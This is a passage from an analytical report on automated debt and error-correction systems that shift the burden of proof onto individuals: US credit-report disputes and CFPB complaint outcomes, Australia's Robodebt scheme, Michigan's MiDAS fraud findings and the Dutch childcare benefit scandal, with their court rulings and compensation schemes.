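*Ward* is harder to reconcile with that principle. A jury awarded Robbin Ward $500,000 for emotional distress after a debt collector verified his daughter's rent arrears as his. The Tenth Circuit cancelled the award in July 2026. By then, evidence showed that the online rental application had come from an internet address at the daughter's workplace, and that she had posted videos of herself living in the flat. The court disregarded this evidence because the collector had not known about it at the time. Ward had hurt his own case by insisting that the thief was a stranger, even though the application contained his daughter's pay stubs. Still, if a collector can defend itself by showing that it did not know such facts, it has little reason to ask the landlord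 where the application came from.

The court also held that judges, not juries, should decide whether an error is readily verifiable. Lawyers at Troutman, which defends furnishers, expect that consumers will need to provide much more evidence when they first file a dispute. An FTC identity theft report will not be enough if it rests only on the consumer's word. Orrick's *Court rules in favor of furnisher in FCRA identity theft dispute* (2026) describes a man who disputed a 2019 car loan in 2025, when evidence may have been harder to find. He sent an FTC report and his identification documents, and lost in April 2026.

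Consumers have won some of these cases. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit reverses FCRA lawsuit against Nissan over lease dispute* (2025), an appeals court ruled that a jury could find Nissan's reporting of a disputed lease inaccurate. The same court had earlier ruled that furnishers must investigate every dispute a bureau forwards, even one they consider frivolous, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit finds no exception under FCRA* (2023).

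### False entries that nobody has seen

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) limits who can sue in federal court. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his TransUnion report flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, who had similar alerts.

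TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people whose files carried false alerts during the period at issue. The Court allowed those 1,853 to claim damages for the alerts. It ruled, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 could not, because an alert that no outsider had seen had caused them no concrete harm. It compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer never sent.

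TransUnion therefore owed no damages for about 77% of the false alerts, although it had produced all the false alerts by the same careless method. Under the ruling, someone who finds a false entry before applying for a mortgage can dispute it, but if the bureau refuses to correct it, she may be unable to claim damages in federal court until a lender has seen it.

### Complaints and the regulator, 2024 to 2026

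The results of most disputes are private, but the CFPB publishes the outcomes of complaints submitted to it. Its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts about 3.9 million complaints against the three big bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025. Monthly volume had risen almost 3,000% since January 2020. The National Consumer Law Center puts the number at 5 million for 2025 alone. The number of people is smaller, because someone who complains about all three bureaus is counted three times.

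ProPublica calculated how often the bureaus reported giving "relief", which usually means changing something on the credit report. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to drop in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate held fairly steady. The CFPB's new leadership stopped nearly all of the agency's work in February 2025, but Equifax remained bound by the order it had signed a month earlier.

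The CFPB found that Experian reported relief for fewer complaints, as well as for a smaller percentage of them. An increase in baseless complaints could lower a bureau's relief rate even if it treated honest people the same as before, but Experian's complaints would have had to increase about twentyfold in a year for this alone to explain the fall in its rate.

The order may explain Equifax's steadier rate, but it does not mention complaints to the CFPB, and Equifax had a year to make many of the changes. Clyburn's letter suggests another explanation. Equifax's policy since May 2022 has been to treat every complaint from the CFPB as coming from the consumer or an authorised representative, so it had less scope to dismiss complaints as the work of third parties. A comparison of three companies, only one of which had an order, cannot separate these causes. Experian's rate collapsed while it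 faced a CFPB lawsuit over its dispute handling, so an active lawsuit was evidently not enough to keep relief high.

The longer record fits the view that supervision matters. Clyburn reports that about 25% of complaints led to relief in 2019 and only 4.1% in 2021. The CFPB publicly criticised the bureaus in January 2022, and the relief rate recovered over the next few years. In 2025, after the CFPB pulled back, the rate fell at two of the three bureaus. None of these figures measures how many complaints deserved relief, and a bureau could raise its rate by deleting accurate debts.

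### Credit repair firms, bots and AI agents

Experian told ProPublica that some credit repair firms mislead customers into believing that they can remove accurate information. Under the Act, a bureau must delete a disputed item if it cannot complete its investigation in time, so a firm that sends enough disputes may get a true debt removed simply because the furnisher was too busy to answer.

Bureaus do not have to investigate disputes that third parties submit without the consumer's permission, so they try to identify these submissions. Between 2019 and 2021 they discarded at least 13.8 million submissions for this reason, according to Clyburn, and Experian kept no count. TransUnion's total rose by 37% between 2020 and 2021. Its staff guide treated several envelopes of the same size and colour as a sign of a credit repair firm. Experian looked for similar ink, fonts and wording, and Equifax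 looked for identical language from the same postal area. The CFPB publishes template letters for consumers, and it found that the bureaus had dismissed legitimate complaints that used them.

The bureaus could have measured how often these filters were wrong by calling a random sample of the people whose letters they threw away. Clyburn asked the CFPB to consider auditing a sample. Without such a sample, no one can quantify the bureaus' claim that most complaints are illegitimate or their critics' claim that the filters catch honest people.

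AI makes the filters less reliable. The CFPB warns in its 2025 report that large language models and "AI Agents" complicate the problem and "create greater demands on government and companies generally", though it does not estimate how many complaints they write. A credit repair firm can now use software to word every letter differently, which defeats a search for repeated phrases, while honest people who ask the same AI system for help may send letters that sound alike. These tools also make disputing easier for everyone, including people who would otherwise have given up and people who know they owe the money.

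The Equifax order requires the company to track how often each furnisher gives illogical replies, how often it confirms disputed entries and how often consumers have to dispute its entries again. Equifax must then identify furnishers whose persistent failures justify removing their data. Mass disputes could distort the last two measures, but the first works even when bots write the letters, because a reply that contradicts the furnisher's own earlier data still shows a failure by the furnisher.

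## Robodebt and the debts recipients had to disprove

A welfare agency that wrongly decides someone owes it money can take that money directly from the person's next benefit payment or tax refund. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, using a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving the first class action settlement, Murphy (2021) called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". By then the government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the debts.

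### From tax records to debt collectors

People on benefits told Centrelink, the benefits arm of the Department of Human Services, what they earned each fortnight. Employers told the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) what they had paid each worker over the year. The department's software compared the two sets of figures and picked out people whose employers had reported higher earnings than the people themselves had. It found 866,857 possible overpayments in the three financial years from July 2010. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) into how the department used these figures, and the overview of her report appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

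The department then wrote to these people, with phrases such as "You need to tell us", and sent them to a website to confirm or correct the employer's figure. Its staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Someone who logged on saw an employer's name, a period and a total. Some people confirmed the total because it was what they had earned that year, and nobody warned them that the department would use their answer to calculate a debt.

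Anyone who disagreed needed payslips or bank statements that could be five years old, although the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. Others never saw the letter because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked.

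If the person confirmed the total, could not explain the difference or did not reply, the software spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit. The department could then automatically add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee".

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, an advocacy group's selection from later chapters of the report, describes how the department collected the money. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began deducting from their payments. It could also take former recipients' tax refunds and savings, and its software generated most of the notices used to do this. Some people were threatened with an order banning them from leaving the country.

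The penalty required a finding that the person had broken the law by not reporting a change in income. Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered what evidence would justify that finding. Later internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report. The department therefore used the same calculation to attribute both a debt and an offence to the person.

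### How averaging makes an honest report look false

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and goes on benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the ATO that it paid her A$26,000 that year, and the software divides this by 26.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
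| Her actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| On benefits? | no | yes |
| Her report to Centrelink | none needed | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

All 13 of her honest reports now look false. Under a simplified income test, for example, the benefit might be A$550 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$100, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. With the penalty, the department demands A$6,435 from someone who owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay in the first half of the year by the same amount, but she claimed no benefits then, so this does not reduce the debt.

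If her employer had given the exact dates she worked, the software would have put the money in the right fortnights. But employers only had to give the financial year, and exact dates would not have helped someone whose hours changed from week to week.

Deanna Amato, whose court case later helped end the scheme, had a year much like this. She worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department averaged her pay over all twelve months.

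Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, used government data on people who received benefits between 2010 and 2019 to examine how common steady pay was. He presented the results in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* and summarised them on the website Austaxpolicy. Among recipients who had earnings, income was stable over a financial year for less than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on unemployment and student benefits, and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income, and more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

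When pay is irregular, averaging would rarely have produced the right figure for a given fortnight. A particular debt could still be genuine, since someone with irregular hours can also misreport them. The data came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, so the government could have checked for the problem with averaging before sending any letters.

### What officers did before

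The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it had used the results differently.

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | about 20,000 a year, chosen as the likeliest and largest overpayments | 866,857 planned from the first three years of data |
| A mismatch with tax data | a reason to investigate | enough for a debt if the person could not explain it |
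| Who obtained pay records | an officer, who could require them from the employer | the recipient |
| Averaging | in limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | automatic unless the department accepted other information |
| Period examined | one year at a time | several years, going back about five |

Making recipients obtain their own pay records did the most to shift the burden of correcting errors onto them. An officer could legally compel an employer to hand over its payroll records, but a former employee could only ask. The department sometimes already had relevant evidence from the person or employer, but in January 2017 a Centrelink whistleblower said that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against it. The whistleblower also said that the system counted some people's income twice because it failed to match employers' names correctly.

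### The government's case for the scheme

The government expected a package of welfare measures in its 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Recipients had to report their earnings, and some reported them incorrectly. At 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to check the first 866,857 mismatches. An online system could contact everyone and give each person a chance to correct the figures. An in-house government lawyer later defended averaging "as a last resort" for people who did not provide their income details.

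But a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, as the case of the woman with A$26,000 shows. Holmes also thought that officers had probably already recovered most of the money by choosing the worst 20,000 files each year. Averaging was meant to be a last resort, but it became the usual result. In trials during 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

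### Warnings, reviews and lost cases

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on a person's actual income each fortnight. In February 2015, officials advised two ministers, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Within two weeks of Morrison's approval, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. Holmes found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

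The scheme's faults became public soon after the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By January 2017 newspapers were publishing many stories about false debts, and some people had first heard of theirs from a debt collector. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. According to Holmes, the two departments misled the Ombudsman's office about their legal advice. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the system calculated accurate debts from the available information, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

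People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, but they first had to work out how the debt had been calculated, because the notice did not explain it. According to Murphy, tribunal members had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The department applied each ruling to the person who had won and continued to average other recipients' income.

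If the department thought the tribunal was wrong, it could have appealed to a higher level, but it would have risked losing the whole scheme instead of the one debt it had already lost. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out that the argument had worked.

Internal reviews were limited in the same way. An officer could correct one person's debt by recalculating it from payslips, but this left the method in place. According to the excerpts from the Commission's report, the departments did not examine the scheme as a whole even when people died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

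In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalised. The following year a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish it. The Department of Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend the method and obtain a ruling.

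By conceding to the few people who persisted, the department avoided a decision that would have helped everyone else. This approach worked until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged data alone could not support a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer create debts solely from averaged tax data.

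### Why the debts were unlawful

A recipient owed a debt only if she had received a benefit she was not entitled to, and her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. An official therefore needed evidence of her earnings in those fortnights. Dividing her yearly total by 26 did not provide it unless something else showed that her pay was steady. Her failure to reply was not evidence of her earnings either.

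The Federal Court made a declaration to this effect in Amato's case on 27 November 2019, with the government's consent. In *Prygodicz*, the class action that followed, Justice Murphy made a similar declaration for the whole group. It applied to debts that officials had based solely on averaged tax data, with nothing to suggest steady earnings. Debts they had calculated from payslips remained valid, even if the person had sent the payslips in response to a Robodebt letter.

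Suppose two men had each really been overpaid A$800. One ignored the letter, so the department averaged his income, and the government later cancelled the debt and refunded whatever it had taken. The other sent in his payslips and had to pay. Some genuine debts normally go uncollected when the claimant has to prove them, but here the man who cooperated ended up worse off. Of about 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 received nothing from the 2021 settlement, mostly because the department had calculated their debts from information they supplied.

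### What the scheme cost

The department collected about A$751 million in averaged debts from about 381,000 people. In 2020 the government began to refund this money and cancelled what remained unpaid. It then agreed to pay A$112 million to settle the class action. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, comprising up to A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million to run the payment scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million.

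| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings expected from the whole 2015 package | 1,700 |
| Averaged debts claimed | 1,763 |
| Averaged debts collected, then refunded | 751 |
| Costs to government agencies | 971 |
| First settlement | 112 |
| Second settlement, at most | 548.5 |

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion but gave no breakdown. The debts claimed and the two settlements add up to A$2.42 billion, so the total probably includes the cancelled debts. If so, it is misleading, because about A$1 billion of it was money the government never collected and had no legal basis to demand.

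The refunds cancel out the collections, which leaves agency costs and settlements of about A$1.63 billion, nearly as much as the government had hoped to save. The figure is rough because Money magazine does not say exactly what the agency costs include, and because the calculation leaves out whatever the department lawfully recovered using payslips.

Taxpayers, including some recipients, bore these costs. The government claimed the savings in its 2015 budget, but the largest settlement came 11 years later, after the coalition that introduced the scheme had left office. In the invented example of Rule A, the record holder profited by making people disprove their debts. A minister who expects someone else to pay the later costs has a similar incentive, even if the government as a whole loses money.

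### Two settlements and a long wait

The first settlement mostly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. Each person's share came from a simple interest formula based on how much the government had taken and how long it had kept the money. Money magazine reports that 54% of people who received a payment got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50.

The class action had also sought damages for distress and claimed that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that they knew and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of government documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Until then, recipients had lacked records showing how the government had treated them, as well as the records they needed to disprove their debts. Two members of the class used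 the documents to challenge the first settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The government agreed to the second settlement before a court could decide the question.

About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement. If the government took money a person did not owe, that person can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving anything more. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government took, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and sometimes more for other harm. A litigation funder, which had spent about A$5.9 million on the case, receives A$35 million from the compensation fund, less than half what it had requested.

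The settlement again requires people to come forward. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), they had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their claim, although the court later admitted some latecomers. The first settlement had not required registration. Beach put the registration rate at about 34% and accepted that some people may not have registered because they struggle to deal with bureaucracy. Any compensation left over returns to the government. One person objected that victims would have to document harm from a time when many could not afford a doctor. Beach expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents.

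Someone who repaid a false debt in January 2017 would have waited three and a half years for a refund and almost six for the first compensation. Beach's judgment estimates that all the fixed payments will arrive by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives an earlier date, the end of 2026, and reports that the government planned a law to exempt the money from tax and income tests. Without the income test exemption, the compensation could have reduced someone's welfare payments.

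Some of the harm cannot be repaired. People told the court that they had felt branded as welfare cheats, and several described thoughts of suicide. Two mothers whose sons had died spoke at the hearing in June 2026. Under the second settlement, people can claim if a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them and that death left them with a psychiatric illness. People who found their old payslips and cleared themselves before the department claimed a debt get nothing for their time and worry, because they were never part of the class action.

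The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection, and that Parliament restore a six-year time limit on recovery. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on social security. These changes would have helped people who disputed their debts. But a pause during disputes does not help someone who never saw the letter, and most people in the 2015 trials did not respond, so they needed the department to check each debt before claiming it.

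### The tax office's letters to employers

In November 2026 critics accused the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) of repeating Robodebt, this time against employers. Australian employers must pay into their workers' retirement savings, known as superannuation, and owe a charge if they do not pay in full and on time. The ATO had been sending employers "nudge" letters about possible unpaid charges. Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*, reported that Treasurer Jim Chalmers had confirmed a pause while the ATO improved its processes. The ATO said that unpaid superannuation exceeded A$7 billion a year and that it had collected A$2.2 billion in charges.

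The amount collected does not refute the accusation, since Robodebt also collected hundreds of millions of dollars. It would be more useful to know how many letters were wrong, and whether the ATO creates a debt when an employer fails to reply. If the ATO does this from mismatched data alone, the comparison with Robodebt is fair. Otherwise the comparison is much weaker, because an employer runs the payroll and can usually show what it paid, whereas Robodebt recipients had to produce old payslips from jobs they had often left years before. The ATO also paused its letters while the accusation was still in the news, but Robodebt continued for almost three years after its faults became public.

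## Wrongful fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

Robodebt added a 10% penalty to debts that officials calculated from averaged income. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar average to conclude that people had lied, then charged them up to four times the supposed debt. In the Netherlands, tax officials reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents and recorded some of them as having acted on purpose. Both governments inferred intent from a mismatch, a missed reply or a gap in paperwork, because wage records and childcare receipts do not show what a person intended.

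### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. State law defined fraud as an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misstatement or omission. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS produced fraud findings.

MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to split the wages by week, but if an employer did not, the software spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Anyone who had claimed benefits during that quarter then seemed to have been working at the time. In Khadija Cole's case, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, the agency decided that she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to the end of June 2014,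 and that it had overpaid her by $362 each week. It charged her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824.

A discrepancy triggered a questionnaire that asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why she believed she was entitled to benefits. Three of the eight possible answers to the second question produced a finding of fraud even if she had denied intending to deceive: that she needed the money, that someone else had reported for her, and that someone else had filed the claim for her, which a victim of identity theft would naturally choose.

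Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. Because MiDAS looked back over six years of claims, many claimants had long since stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. Those who had chosen electronic contact got a generic email that told them to log in but did not mention fraud. The agency also kept sending letters to addresses after the post office had returned earlier ones. If a claimant did not reply, the software recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency.

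The agency then sent two notices that had the same title and form number but did not mention each other. One explained the overpayment, and the other announced the fraud finding without explaining why the agency thought the error was deliberate. The penalty was twice the overpayment for overpayments under $500 and four times for larger ones, with interest of 1% a month. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days could lose her tax refunds and part of her wages.

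### Silence as an admission

Courts can also rule by default against a defendant who ignores a lawsuit, since otherwise anyone could escape a claim by not responding. But the plaintiff normally has to show first that the papers were properly served, whereas Michigan's agency did not check whether anyone had received its questionnaires.

Silence is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters are more likely than honest people to stay silent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flagged claimants committed fraud, and that 60% of them ignore the questionnaire, compared with 50% of the honest claimants. The silent group then contains 60 fraudsters and 450 honest people, so the chance that a silent person committed fraud is about 12%, barely more than the 10% before the agency wrote to anyone. For silence to make fraud more likely than not, fewer than 60 of the 900 honest claimants could fail to reply, and an agency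 that writes to abandoned accounts cannot expect so few.

Claimants were responsible for some of the missed replies. They had agreed to keep their contact details up to date. Patti Jo Cahoo, whom the agency charged $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380, admitted that she regularly deleted its emails, and someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. That may justify holding her to a missed deadline, but ignoring an email in 2014 is very weak evidence that she lied in 2013.

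The agency had received better advice. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the punishment seemed too harsh. But CSG also recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions and that the form not leave people thinking a reply was voluntary. The agency's new questionnaire dropped the earlier form's warning that silence would lead to a fraud finding. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, later testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision rules and that nobody had acted on his advice, according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

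The US Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, although the agency had already stopped the practice in August.

### What the 93% figure counts

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them had found it wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in this batch were not fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the computer alone had decided these cases. The error rate was lower once the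 state had finished its review. The final totals, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover cases that nobody had appealed.

| | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases the computer started and an investigator then handled | 22,589 | 44% |

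The last two rows add up to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of all the findings. The state reversed nearly half of the investigators' findings, a smaller share than for the software alone, although the investigators may have received stronger cases. Staff could use the same decision rules as the computer, so a person who entered "no reply" reached the same result.

People whose fraud findings were reversed usually still owed some money. The Talent Investment Agency says that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Kristen Mendyk, for instance, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. People like her were wrongly found to have intended fraud, and the penalty for that made up most of their bill.

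Some people who had committed fraud probably had their findings overturned as well. In the review that followed a 2017 court settlement, examiners overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. They also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the first half of the cases with staff involvement. Missing weekly figures had counted against the claimant when MiDAS was deciding cases, but they counted against the agency in the review, so examiners reversed thousands of findings. The 93% therefore measures how often the agency could not support an accusation of fraud, which is not quite the same as how many of the accused were honest.

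Michigan had a financial reason not to examine its fraud findings too closely. The fund that held penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Much like the record holder under the hypothetical Rule A, the agency profited from its own errors, but it could also collect five times the debt. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds were small compared with the number of reversals, partly because the agency had often not yet collected anything.

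### Bauserman, Cahoo and the $20 million

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website before the deadline. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before considering the information he had sent. In September it declared its own findings "null and void" and returned the money. Teddy Broe missed his deadline because the notices went to an online account that he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency took his refunds too, and at first rejected his appeal as late.

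Both men sued the state, which argued that they had other remedies. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an earlier test, which weighed several factors, and refused damages under it in this case. Three months later Michigan agreed to pay $20 million.

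Few of the people MiDAS had accused received any of the settlement money. In 2019 the same court had ruled that the six-month limit for filing a claim ran from the first seizure of money. Bauserman had sued on 9 September 2015, so the settlement covered only people whose first loss came on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), from a Michigan political news service, reports that the agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. The cut-off reduced the group to 8,205, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

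Each of those 3,206 received an award for the money the state had taken and a flat supplement of $1,139. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to those who had suffered hardship such as eviction or bankruptcy. The fund had grown with interest to nearly $21 million, but lawyers' fees and administration took more than a third of it, leaving $13.2 million for the claimants. Nakeya Brown drove from Florida to object that she had been left out. An administrative judge had earlier ruled her ineligible for benefits because she had quit her job. She denied quitting, but the settlement judge said he had no power to reopen that ruling.

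Cahoo and four others sued the agency's staff and contractors in federal court. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*, they alleged that the agency often refused to give claimants the information MiDAS had used against them. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) let their due process claim proceed. But the district court refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS had accused, because people's experiences differed too much. It thought a class action might suit people the agency had found guilty only because they did not reply. The plaintiffs in that position had gone through bankruptcy without listing their claims against the agency, so the court considered them unsuitable to represent the others.

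That left individual claims, which two agency supervisors defeated in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). American officials are immune from damages unless they violate clearly established law. The court had earlier relied on cases about governments that cut off benefits without a hearing. Evidence now showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits, and that the agency had sent notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money. No earlier case had found such a procedure unlawful, so the supervisors were immune. Immunity can therefore protect officials who invent a new way to accuse people, because no court has yet had the chance to rule it unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

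Michigan's legislature has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025), the agency agreed in a later case about pandemic benefits not to collect overpayments until people had used up their rights to protest or appeal. Under that rule, Bauserman would have kept his refund while the agency read his reply. Fraud remains a serious problem, and the agency paid billions to fraudsters during the pandemic (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

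### Dutch parents and the all-or-nothing rule

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and childcare costs, and must pay part of the cost themselves. The tax administration checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Suppose a year's care costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,800 and a mother owes €1,200. If she could prove that she had paid only €900 of her share, a proportionate rule would reduce her benefit a little. For years, however, the administration treated parents in her position as having no entitlement and reclaimed the entire benefit, €10,800 in this example, although the childcare had taken place and the provider had received most of the money.

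Paying benefits first and checking claims later makes fraud easy. In 2013, news that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits led politicians to demand tougher controls. The administration began to investigate whole childminding agencies. In 2014, because it suspected one agency in Eindhoven, it stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used that agency. It had not yet established whether any particular parent had done something wrong.

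It also used a risk-scoring model, trained on past applications, to pick out those that seemed most likely to contain errors. An employee then examined the highest-scoring applications without being told what had raised their scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. The model did not decide that anyone had committed fraud, but combined with the all-or-nothing rule it was very harmful. A missing receipt could cost one parent €10,800, while a neighbour whose application nobody examined lost nothing for the same mistake.

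Officials could also label a parent's debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence". The label barred her from a payment plan based on what she could afford, so parents whom officials had judged dishonest had to repay the fastest. The government later accepted that officials had often used the label without good grounds. As in Michigan, people could lose their homes over debts they might have managed without a finding about their state of mind.

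Parents who appealed usually lost, even if their mistake was small and honest. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, read the law as requiring the administration to reclaim everything. In October 2019, although the law had not changed, the court held that the administration could consider what a parent had actually paid and how much harm full repayment would cause. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict reading for too long.

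In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax administration. The government resigned the following month. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024 and warned that the same thing could happen again. Affected parents had nobody to turn to, because each institution could blame something else. Officials could blame the law, judges could blame parliament, and parliament could blame the officials who were supposed to apply its rules sensibly.

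### €30,000 on light proof

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged, without requiring them to show what they had lost. After a parent applied, officials quickly checked their own files for signs that she was a victim. A full assessment followed later.

The full assessments took until the end of 2025, five years after the promise. By then officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, although some exceptional cases remained open, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000 and 40% received more, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The average payment was about €40,400, so payments above the minimum averaged around €56,000. Payments totalled slightly more than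 €1.7 billion, which implies that the state recognised roughly 42,000 parents and rejected about 27,000 other applications.

In early 2026 the government had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, more than six times what it had paid in this main compensation. The budget also covers administration, parents' debts, payments to their children and claims for further damage.

A flat sum spares victims from proving their losses, but officials still have to establish who is a victim. Larger sums attract more ineligible applicants, and everyone has to wait while officials examine those applications. In Michigan, by contrast, awards were smaller and less certain, and 61% of those eligible never claimed. To avoid long delays, a generous scheme needs a quick way to identify victims. The Dutch check worked best where the administration's own files showed that it had reclaimed everything or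 applied the label, because the parent then had nothing to prove.

### The case for individual proof

Legislators asked the government in how many cases the compensation exceeded the actual losses. The published answer gives the amounts paid but not the number of such cases. To count them, officials would have to work out each family's actual losses, which the flat sum was meant to avoid.

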